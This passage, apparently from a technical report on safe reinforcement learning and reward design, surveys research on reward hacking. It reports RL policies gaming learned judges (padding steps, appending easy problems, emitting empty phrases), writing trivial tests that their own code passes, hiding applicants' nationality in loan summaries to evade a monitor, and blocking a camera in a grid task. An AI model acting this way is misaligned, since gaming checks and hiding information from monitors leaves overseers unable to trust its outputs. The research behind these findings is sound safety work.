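Sauté RL doesn't prevent violations during training, when the policy is still learning what uses up the budget. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) changes the starting budget as training progresses and claims that this can reduce these violations.

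### Reaching the goal before the unsafe set

Stage rewards and discounting both disappear if the objective is simply the probability of finishing safely. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, study this objective, known as reach-avoid. The designer specifies a set of safe states and a target set inside it. The best policy maximises the probability V of reaching the target before leaving the safe set:

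- V(s) = 1 if s is in the target set.
- V(s) = 0 if s is outside the safe set.
- Otherwise, V(s) is the expected value of V in the next state, under the action that makes this highest.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some policy achieves the maximum without randomising or remembering the past. After the jar's fourth transfer, taking a fresh grip is now clearly the better choice. It gives a 98% chance of reaching the shelf, compared with 30% for carrying on, and the 100 extra steps carry no penalty.

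The cabinet example is less reassuring because yanking stores the object more often than gentle opening (60% against 40%), so a reach-avoid policy yanks despite the risk of toppling the cabinet. The theorem assumes that every attempt ends either in the target set or outside the safe set, so a harmless fumble that ends the attempt must count as leaving the safe set, just as toppling the cabinet does.

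A designer who cares about the difference would need a separate limit on toppling. With that limit set at 2%, the best mixture of the two policies again yanks in 40% of attempts and stores the object in 48%.

### Keeping a way back

All of these methods need someone to specify which states or events are unsafe. Another approach is to require that the robot can always return to a state known to be safe. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that most exploration algorithms assume an ergodic environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other. This assumption implies that the agent can eventually recover from any mistake, which is false for a robot helicopter that can crash.

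They therefore restrict the agent to policies that leave it able to return to its home state. Suppose the agent follows one policy until a random time, then switches to a return policy. The first policy is δ-safe if some return policy then reaches the home state with probability at least δ. In the method of Achiam and colleagues, δ instead denotes the limit on policy change.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that safety is a property of policies, not states. In one of their examples, the same state and action occur in both a safe policy and an unsafe one, because safety depends on how often the agent visits that state. If a rough movement has a 2% chance of ruining the grip, a policy that makes it once is 98% safe, and one that makes it fifty times is about 36% safe.

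When the environment is uncertain, the agent may know that a way back exists without knowing which one it is. For example, if the only exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right and a wrong turn is fatal, the agent shouldn't go in. Planning with dynamics averaged over the possible environments can also be misleading. Suppose a drawer is equally likely to never jam or to jam forever once shut. An average model would predict that each pull works half the time, so enough pulls would surely open it, but there is a 50% chance that the drawer will never open again.

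Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Their algorithm replaces the requirement with a stricter one that is easier to compute. It first finds a return policy using average dynamics and a deduction for uncertainty. It then explores under a limit based on how well that policy would do. The result is safe if the agent's beliefs about the environment are right, but it may avoid some safe places. The algorithm could handle grids of up to 50 × 100 squares.

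*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies a similar rule to states. The agent may count a state as safe only if it can get from there back to its starting state through other safe states. Such rules are too strict for some robot tasks. A robot can carry the jar back from the shelf, but one that cooks or glues something can never return to its starting state. For such tasks the designer has to loosen the rule, for example by letting the robot return to any state in which nothing is damaged.

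Learning by trial and error is unlikely to succeed if mistakes can't be assumed to be reversible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves negative results for agents in general environments and argues that progress in AI won't by itself remove the problem. It proposes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and still has formal performance guarantees.

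*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot one policy for the task and a recovery policy that only has to return it to a nearby safe state. A learned network, the safety critic, estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. If the estimate for the task policy's next action is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

The robot learns about danger before it starts the task, from recorded violations that people produce deliberately. In the block-lifting task, they guided the arm towards a block and added random movements to make toppling likely. Without this preparation, performance dropped sharply. The standard block-lifting dataset had 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results.

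Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks by the ratio of successes to violations during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it was 3 times higher, based on three runs per method.

The critic's discount factor can again delay recovery until it is too late. With a factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1, a violation that is sure to happen triggers the recovery policy only when it is less than about 230 steps away. If the violation became unavoidable 300 steps in advance, the recovery policy cannot prevent it. With a factor of 1, the critic would estimate the probability of a violation without discounting it.

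In most tasks, the recovery policy had already taken over when a violation occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because a robot could call a person when the recovery policy takes over. But the same pattern would appear if the policy took over too late to prevent the violation, or if it was bad at recovering. If it took over too late, calling a person might not help either.

Relative reachability is a broader version of the same idea. It compares the agent's current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, and adds a penalty for every state that has become harder to reach. If all states are reachable from the baseline and breaking the jar makes half of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer doesn't have to list broken jars as a hazard. However, the measure also penalises intended changes that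 can't be reversed, and estimating which states are reachable is hard for a robot with camera images as input.

### What the designer must know in advance

The methods differ in how much they demand before training begins.

| Method | Knowledge of hazards | Knowledge of dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | A cost for each unsafe event and a limit | None in advance, since it estimates costs from attempts |
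| Sauté RL | A safety cost at every step and a total budget | None in advance, though it can use a learned model |
| Reach-avoid | Exact safe and target sets | The probability of every transition |
| Return to a home state | A home state and a required probability of return | A correct range of possible dynamics and their probabilities |
| Recovery RL | Recorded violations and a signal when a new one occurs | None in advance, since it learns from recordings and attempts |
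| Relative reachability | A baseline for comparison | A way to estimate which states are reachable |

The methods that need the least knowledge of dynamics learn from violations, so some harm has to happen first, either by accident during training or under supervision. Methods that can rule out harm in advance need a model of the environment, and their guarantees hold only if the model is right. For the jar, the model would have to predict how a grip weakens over several transfers.

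A robot also can't control a risk that its sensors don't measure. If nothing records the overlap between the fingers and the jar, the robot counts no risk of slipping at any transfer, and the budget never falls. Likewise, the safety critic can't distinguish a 16 mm overlap from a 10 mm one if they look alike to the camera, as a full and an empty drawer do.

These methods were tested on much shorter or simpler tasks than the ones in this example. Sauté RL controlled pendulums, a reaching arm and small simulated vehicles, and Recovery RL steered through mazes and lifted one block without toppling others. Huang and colleagues (2026) evaluated existing policies on long manipulation tasks, but didn't test whether a risk budget or a recovery policy would have lowered the rate of 0.075.

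## Looking well organised to a learned judge of steps

Many of the checks in the examples so far were fixed rules, such as a gripper on a handle or a budget of 25 mm. A designer can read a fixed rule and look for gaps in it. In a mathematical argument, usually no rule separates good steps from bad ones, so researchers train a process reward model to score the steps, much as others train progress models to score a robot's camera images. The gaps in a learned judge are harder to find. They occur where its training examples were few or misleading, and a policy that makes thousands of attempts can reach them before a person finds them.

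### How a model learns to score reasoning

Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of judge on grade-school mathematics. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether a solution's final answer was right, while a process reward model is trained on feedback on every step. As Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues recount in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), both led to similar rates of right answers, but feedback on steps reduced the number of solutions that reached a right answer by bad reasoning.

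Lightman and colleagues then made their own comparison with harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a language model. A positive step is correct and moves towards the answer, a neutral step is correct but doesn't, and any other step is negative. The labellers stopped at the first negative step in each solution. A model based on GPT-4 learned to predict these labels, and it scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct.

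To test the judge, they had another model write many solutions to each of 500 new problems and kept the one the judge scored highest. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, and the process reward model beat the outcome reward model however many solutions there were to choose from.

The neutral label points to a possible weakness. In an early phase of the labelling, people built solutions one step at a time, and many got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress. The scoring rule that worked best counts neutral steps as correct, so a run of true but useless steps barely lowers the score. This is similar to a robot that lingers. The problem matters less when every candidate is a finished solution.

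Other researchers label steps by their value, which is the chance that a solution continuing from that step will end in the right answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) says value is usually estimated by having a model finish the partial solution many times and counting how often the answer is right. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues for such labels because typical reward models may overlook where an unfinished solution is heading. In the drawer task, a judge of correctness could give full marks for smoothly closing an empty drawer, while a judge of value would give it a low score, but only if the final outcome check covers the drawer's contents.

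### Choosing an answer and training on the score

Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning out of their study. Choosing the best of many finished answers optimises against a judge much less strongly than training a policy to maximise the judge's scores.

Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains a trick that earns a perfect score from the judge. If the judge is used to choose among 1,860 answers to each problem, the trick appears for about 2% of problems, and its appearance on one problem doesn't make it more likely on the next. A training run that samples 512 answers per update produces about 100,000 answers in 200 updates, which gives a 64% chance that the trick appears at least once. When it does, the update makes it more likely to appear again.

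In the evidence Liu and colleagues collected, process reward models often beat outcome reward models at choosing among answers when a task has many steps. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where they can lead to severe reward hacking.

### Three exploits in ScalePRM

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that explains its verdict on each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They needed no human labels or known answers, because a larger model checked each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times and they labelled each step by majority vote. They then used the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and tried several formulas for turning the judge's verdicts into a reward.

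When the reward depended only on the verdict on the whole solution, the policy learned to append a problem it could already solve. On a question about how many minutes a walk with a coffee stop takes, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received the full reward of 1. Under this reward, training scores reached the maximum within 50 to 100 updates while test accuracy fell to almost zero. Training with an outcome reward model lasted until about update 400 and then collapsed too, so this exploit doesn't depend on scoring steps. Rahman and colleagues stopped it with a format rule that allows one answer and nothing after it.

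Another formula also gave credit for the share of correct steps:

reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

Here the judge marks k of the n steps correct, and y is 1 if it accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. Suppose it rejects a five-step solution because of one wrong step. The reward is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the policy splits the other four steps into nineteen, the reward for the same wrong solution rises to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. In training, the number of steps rose steadily along with the reward. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, when it spread simple conversions over several lines. Both solutions were correct, so this example shows padding rather than new errors. However, this formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

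The opposite happened with a formula that divides each step's score by the number of steps in its solution, then subtracts the average over all steps in a group of solutions. Suppose a group contains a ten-step solution and a one-step solution, both entirely correct. The ten steps score 0.1 each and the single step scores 1, so the average is 2/11 ≈ 0.18. Each of the ten steps is about 0.08 below average. Before scaling, the differences total −0.82 for the longer solution and +0.82 for the shorter one. The policy learned to put its whole solution inside one pair of step markers.

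With the format rule in place, training on the judge's overall verdict gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers, so a learned judge can be a good training signal. But this reward gave no credit for individual steps, and most of the benefit seems to come from the judge's written explanations. On three of the benchmarks, accuracy was 41.1% with a judge that explained its step verdicts, 34.0% with one that gave the verdicts alone, and 33.5% with an outcome reward model.

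Using the step verdicts to decide which steps to reinforce raised this to 44.0%. When Rahman and colleagues left out a penalty on extra steps, that formula also led to severe padding, partly because the judge found few errors in very long solutions.

### Sum, average and minimum

These exploits depend heavily on how the reward combines the step scores. The table compares five rules for the case where the trivial steps come after the wrong one.

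| Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good steps and a wrong one (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus seven trivial correct steps | 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One empty remark that the judge accepts (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Padding raises the sum and the average without correcting anything. It can't raise the minimum or the product, because the wrong step still scores 0. But the empty remark gets full marks under every rule except the sum, where it still scores above 0.

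The minimum and the product of the step scores differ when the judge scores good steps slightly below 1. If every step scores 0.98, a three-step solution has a product of 0.94 and a thirty-step solution has a product of 0.55, while the minimum is 0.98 for both. Training on the product would reward a policy for writing fewer steps, even when a problem needs more.

### Training on the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) noticed that people who use process reward models to choose among answers often score each answer by its lowest step reward, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds the rewards up. They blame this mismatch for much of the reward hacking. Their method, PURE, trains on the minimum instead of the sum.

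Suppose a solution's three steps score 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6, where a negative score means the judge considers the step wrong. If the return is the undiscounted sum of scores from a step onward, it is 1.0 for the first step, 0.2 for the second and −0.6 for the third. Before any comparison with other answers, training would make the first step more likely even though the solution fails. If early steps tend to be general remarks about how to approach the problem, the policy learns to make such remarks and never solve anything, as Cheng and colleagues observed.

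PURE gives −0.6 to all three steps, because each of them comes before the worst step or is the worst step. Any later steps would get 0. It does this by changing each score rᵢ to

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

where T is a small number, 0.1 in the experiments. The low score takes almost all the weight, so the three scores become roughly 0, 0 and −0.6. Ordinary code that adds up rewards then produces the minimum.

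Cheng and colleagues trained their judge on the labels from Lightman and colleagues, then used it to train three models on about 8,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. For the last column, training also rewarded right answers on a tenth of the problems.

| Model | Before training | Known answers only | Judge only, minimum | Judge plus 10% known answers |
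|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With the sum, training collapsed at update 25, and average accuracy had fallen to about 30% by update 80. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and reached the same accuracy as training on known answers in about 30% as many updates.

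The figures come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so runs that later went wrong look better than they ended up. Every run that relied on the judge alone ended in reward hacking, in one case at update 270. Someone with access to the right answers has to notice the hacking and go back to an earlier checkpoint. The 4-point gain in the middle row is also less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from one small benchmark, AMC23. The gain on the other four averages 0.6 points. Still, adding some known answers gave the best average for all three models.

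The minimum could not prevent hacking in which the policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The judge scores each step using only what comes before it, so its score for "Thank you." doesn't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Checking answers against known ones for a tenth of the problems stopped this, because a greeting never matches the answer.

Cheng and colleagues also saw answers collapse to a single step when they subtracted an average reward from every step, which made answers with more steps lose more in total. They avoided this by spreading the subtraction over individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes. Rahman and colleagues found the same behaviour with a different judge and a different formula, so it is worth testing for in any method that normalises by the number of steps.

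Adding a check against known answers also has limits. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the judge's scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Neither the judge nor the answer check penalised the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers withheld the reward for repetitive solutions, the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

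### Attacking the judge directly

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tests publicly available judges in three ways, each applying more pressure than the last. Skywork's judges, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of success after each step, and the last estimate is the overall score. Qwen's judge, with 7 billion parameters, checks for errors, and the lowest step score is the overall score.

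They first altered existing solutions or the questions that went with them. The table shows the average change in score for the two larger judges.

| Alteration | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
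| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing hardly changes the scores, which is the right behaviour. But Qwen's judge gives almost the same score without the question, so a high score is weak evidence that a solution answers it. The appended matrix problem in ScalePRM exploited a similar weakness. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that Skywork's judge is better at detecting a swapped question, but these averages suggest the opposite.

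Next, they used the judges' gradients to search for token strings that raise the score of a flawed solution. For the smaller Skywork judge, adding 100 tokens raised the average score on eight unseen solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. Many of the tokens were connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork judge's score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the score from Qwen's judge fell. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to taking the minimum of the step scores, since improving one step does not help if another still scores badly.

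Reinforcement learning gave very different results. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, using only a judge's score as the reward. With the smaller Skywork judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen's judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

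So training completely defeated the judge that best resisted added tokens. The token search could only add text to a flawed solution, and the flawed step kept the minimum score low, but the policy could leave the solution out. Cheng and colleagues found the same failure with their own judge, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

To find out what the Skywork judge had been rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. They attribute this drop of 0.169, which is 43% of the 0.395 gain, to style. The remaining 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning, since rephrasing can also leave a wrong argument intact.

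The policy was small and the problems were hard, so accuracy might have stayed low under any reward. They report no comparison run trained on known answers. Their results are better evidence that the judges can give high scores to bad answers than that these judges would ruin the training of a stronger model. The ScalePRM and PURE experiments show that some judges can improve a stronger model.

### From sound steps to a sound whole

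Lightman and colleagues call process supervision inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, instead of using outcomes as a stand-in. There is a good argument for this in mathematics, where the answer is right if every line follows from the lines before it and the last line answers the question.

The argument holds only if the judge is right about every step. When Rahman and colleagues labelled 75 solutions by hand, their labels agreed with the majority vote on 89% of steps. If disagreements were independent, the labels would match on every step in only about 31% (0.89¹⁰) of ten-step solutions. The solution must also be complete and answer the right question, which step scores alone don't establish. Even a perfect judge of individual steps could have passed the matrix multiplication, which was correct, and the sentence promising to solve the problem, which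 contained no false mathematics.

The same gap appears in the drawer task. If a robot opens the drawer and closes it again without placing the object, it has taken two good steps, so the minimum of their scores is 1. The judge never gives the placing step a 0, because the robot didn't attempt it. Prerequisite gating is still needed to catch missing steps, since taking the minimum only protects against bad ones.

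The argument also fails for physical tasks because small errors can add up, whereas a correct line in a proof stays correct however many lines follow it. In the jar example, five transfers could each score 1, for a minimum of 1, even though the accumulated slips leave the jar about to fall. Taking the minimum would help only if the judge scored how much grip remained.

### What carries over beyond mathematics

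Averaging step scores rewards padding in any task where the policy controls the number of steps, whether the steps are lines of algebra or calls to a search engine. Tool-using agents usually have this control. A robot with a fixed list of three stages can't add more, but it could still benefit from padding if the judge scored every short movement separately. Using the minimum step score can reward inaction in any task where doing nothing counts as making no mistakes.

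No one knows how often policies find these exploits outside mathematics. All the training runs described above used mathematical problems, and the 43% attributed to style comes from one small policy and one judge of written solutions. It can't be used to predict how much a robot would gain by making its movements look smooth. Chen, Qin and colleagues trained visual agents that used tools, but programs checked the agents' evidence, so their results provide little information about learned judges.

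Such judges exist for other tasks. Liu and colleagues list AgentPRM, which estimates the value of an agent's actions and was trained on attempts in a simulated web shop and two game-like environments. They also warn that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format changes. A judge that works well on mathematics therefore needs new tests before it scores an agent's tool calls.

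Adding known answers may be the hardest remedy to transfer to robots. For mathematics, it took answers to about 800 problems, which a program could compare with the policy's. The equivalent for a robot would be to inspect perhaps one attempt in ten in full, including any damage and any skipped precaution. Checking only that a drawer is closed would miss the same failures the judge misses.

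## Exploits that span several stages

A policy can also do one stage badly to get a higher reward in a later one. This is hard to detect from stage-by-stage scores, because they show a slightly weak early stage followed by an excellent one.

A simple example is a coding agent that has to turn a written problem into ten tests and then write code that passes them. Writing the tests is a stage with its own reward, but the tests also check the code in the next stage, so an agent that writes weak tests makes it easier for its own code to pass.

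### How a later reward teaches an earlier action

Suppose an agent writes tests and then code. A judge scores the tests from 0 to 1, and the code's score is the share of those tests it passes. Varied tests score 0.9, but the agent's code passes only 60% of them. One easy test repeated ten times scores 0.8, because the judge deducts points for repetition, but the code always passes.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Sum | Minimum |
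|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The agent doesn't have to plan the exploit to learn it. Suppose it writes varied tests in 90% of its attempts and happens to repeat an easy test in the other 10%, for an average total of 1.53. The total is 0.27 above average for repetition and 0.03 below for variety, so training that reinforces above-average returns favours repetition even though the judge scored it lower. Training on the minimum of the two scores helped against padding, but here it also favours repetition.

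Now suppose the rewards stay the same, but the agent learns to write tests only from the judge's score, not from the reward for the code. The average score is then 0.89. Repetition scores 0.09 below that, so training discourages it.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as following an undesired strategy that earns a high return, where at least two of the steps are necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. For example, a policy might write weak tests and then trivial code that passes them. The weak tests earn little without the code, and the trivial code would fail good tests. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself.

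### The ordinary objective and the MONA objective

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, trains each step only on that step's reward. Only an overseer accounts for the future, by judging whether the action looks useful for the rest of the task. The table shows what each kind of training maximises when the agent chooses action aᵢ in state sᵢ.

| Training | Objective |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …] |
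| MONA | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

E is the expected value over what happens next. In the second row, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The approval can come from a person, a written rule, a trained model or a long research project, as long as it doesn't depend on what the action led to.

The change to the training code is small. The program cuts each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward, then runs the usual updates.

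Approval resembles potential-based shaping, since both can score how promising a situation is. In shaping, the potentials cancel when rewards are summed over a whole episode, but MONA never computes that sum, so approval can change which action is best.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result about incentives using a diagram of the task's causes and effects. An agent has an incentive to control any variable on a path from its action to something it is optimising. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits this to the current step's state, reward and approval. The agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a later reward, but it can still gain from misleading the overseer now.

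Rewarding every stage doesn't by itself remove the incentive to exploit one stage for the sake of another. If training optimises the sum of the stage rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, the agent has an incentive to follow a process that looks good at each stage and also leads to high rewards later. To remove that incentive, training has to optimise each stage only for its own reward.

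### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two objectives in three settings. Two of the settings used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with two steps per attempt and the same supervision for both objectives.

**Tests and code.** The first setting is the coding task above, with 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the fraction of tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The researchers told the model being trained to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve with training.

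After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were making fewer obvious mistakes, but the one with ordinary training already wrote narrower tests. By about step 500 it was repeating one trivial test ten times. When a problem asked for a function to sort a list, its tests used only a list that was already in order, and its function returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The shortcut made the tests easy to pass and saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to the reward.

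Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. MONA removed the agent's incentive to avoid varied tests, but the agent had no direct incentive to prefer them because the reward for tests ignored coverage.

**Loan applications.** In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor, also a language model, penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent earned +1 if its decision matched the label in the data and −1 otherwise. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the label every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore expect an average reward of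 at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for its decisions.

Ordinary training raised the decision score well above that limit, to nearly perfect, while the average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The agent had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh applicant with only $355 a year left after expenses had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that the margin was extremely low for an English applicant with the same finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score didn't, and was close to the best possible without nationality. These results held over five runs.

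In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid the information in the same way. They suspect that the model tended to avoid the subject even before training. So the experiment shows that rewarding decisions can corrupt the summaries written earlier, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor taught the agent to hide anything.

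The researchers also tested whether the exploit needed both steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and letting the copy decide. Early in training, the copy did almost as well with the slanted summaries as the agent did. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests that the agent had learned both to write a code and to read it.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid on which the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and an attempt lasts at most 50 steps. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. If the intended solution took 5 steps, it would earn 0.95, while an exploit that took 15 steps would earn 1.85.

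Here the researchers varied how far ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, it behaved as intended, but with long horizons it learned to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though they could still find a horizon that gave good performance without the exploit. They calculated the approval from a policy that already solved the task correctly, so these results give little evidence about whether a real overseer could provide it.

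In another experiment, MONA training started from a neural network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned the exploit in about as many training steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA therefore does more than keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

### When outcomes leak into approval

The rule against using real outcomes is hard to follow because outcomes are an easy source of step scores. A designer could let a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each action and use the result as approval. This can bring back the exploit, even though the agent can't coordinate with its own future behaviour. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it on loan applications, the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed copy made decisions that matched nationality.

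The same concern applies to process reward models that score a step by the chance of reaching the right answer. If a step raises that chance by exploiting a flawed final check, its score rises too, and optimising one step at a time no longer helps prevent the exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval. In the safest, the overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer finish the task, but this rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out. A less restrictive option is to judge how useful the action looks given that the agent will continue, and they expect this to be the right choice in many cases. A prediction market could be better informed, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality might predict a high reward without saying why. At the other end of the range, the overseer plays out the real task and uses the final reward, which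 is ordinary reinforcement learning.

There is still little independent work on MONA. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, recovered final rates from the original team's released data. The policy from ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA policy blocked it in 0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the original runs, so they confirm the team's findings but don't replicate them.

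Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of an exploit, and the approval was the first minus the second. The best run showed no exploits, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to exploit anything. Most configurations also had only one run, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learned overseer can keep MONA both safe and useful.

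### The argument for supervising process

MONA is one way to carry out a broader proposal, which is to judge AI systems by how they work instead of by the results they get. Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the case in 2022 in an essay for Ought, the organisation then building the research assistant Elicit. Their example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. A reader can trust the answer if the system searched for relevant trials, discarded the biased ones and summarised the rest, even though nobody can check the answer directly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

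1. Many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, provide no outcomes to train on, or provide them too late.
2. Where outcomes are available, any measure of them is a proxy, because nobody can fully specify a goal such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them.
3. A sufficiently capable system trained on the proxy will raise it by the easiest route, even if that means tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.
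4. If people can divide a task into short steps that make sense on their own, they can supervise each step without measuring the outcome, so there is no outcome measure to game.
5. Once developers have built a system around outcomes, it is hard to move away from that design, so they should learn to supervise process now.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which requires a task that divides cleanly into steps and people who can recognise a good step. The premise also fails if the supervised steps later become parts of a system that someone optimises for the final result. In the coding task, both agents received rewards for their steps, and the one with ordinary training still exploited those rewards.

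Ought concedes that training a whole system on one metric can almost always improve that metric. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones and performed much better. Ought hopes that process-based systems could stay that way by rejecting changes that improve results but make their parts harder to understand. One reader doubted this because maintainers would be under strong pressure to optimise for results. The reply was that maintainers also have a practical reason to resist, because a system tuned only for results may behave badly in new situations.

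Another reader suggested that people with limited time for supervision might do better to use it to specify the outcome more carefully. This seems right for some stage rewards. A scale in the drawer would catch a missing object with less human effort than having a person approve every movement. But a better outcome check doesn't help with harm that appears only years later, or that nobody knows how to measure.

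### Harm that the overseer doesn't foresee

The jar that slips 6 mm in every transfer is a difficult case for MONA. An overseer who sees a firm grip might approve all five transfers, and the jar would still fall in the sixth stage. MONA may even do worse than ordinary training here. In ordinary training, the penalty for the broken jar can teach the agent to take a fresh grip earlier, if discounting doesn't shrink the penalty too much. MONA doesn't pass the penalty back to earlier stages, so the agent learns this only if the overseer approves of fresh grips.

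Farquhar and colleagues accept that choosing the safest-looking action at each step may still lead to disaster. They reply that training no longer searches for such a path, and that stumbling on one by accident is much less dangerous than optimising for it. This argument is convincing for the hidden nationality, which an agent is unlikely to encode by chance, but less convincing for a weakening grip, which can occur without any search.

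The overseer could study the dangers at length before training, or learn from earlier breakages to disapprove of a 10 mm overlap. But each time the overseer learns from a breakage, some information about outcomes enters the approval.

### Gaming the approval in one step

MONA doesn't address exploits that are rewarded immediately. Suppose the drawer is open and the check on closing still doesn't test for the object. Shutting the drawer earns a reward of 1 immediately, while trying to place the object has an expected reward of 0.4, so a myopic agent without approval shuts the drawer. Approval based only on predicted later stage rewards would add 0.4 for placing, since closing the drawer would then earn 1 in 40% of attempts, but the total of 0.8 would still be less than 1. The overseer has to value a stored object for its own sake or disapprove of shutting an empty drawer.

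Similarly, in the coding experiment, the MONA agent sometimes wrote a function with a separate answer for each test. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this under the final reward, but it was a patch for one particular exploit.

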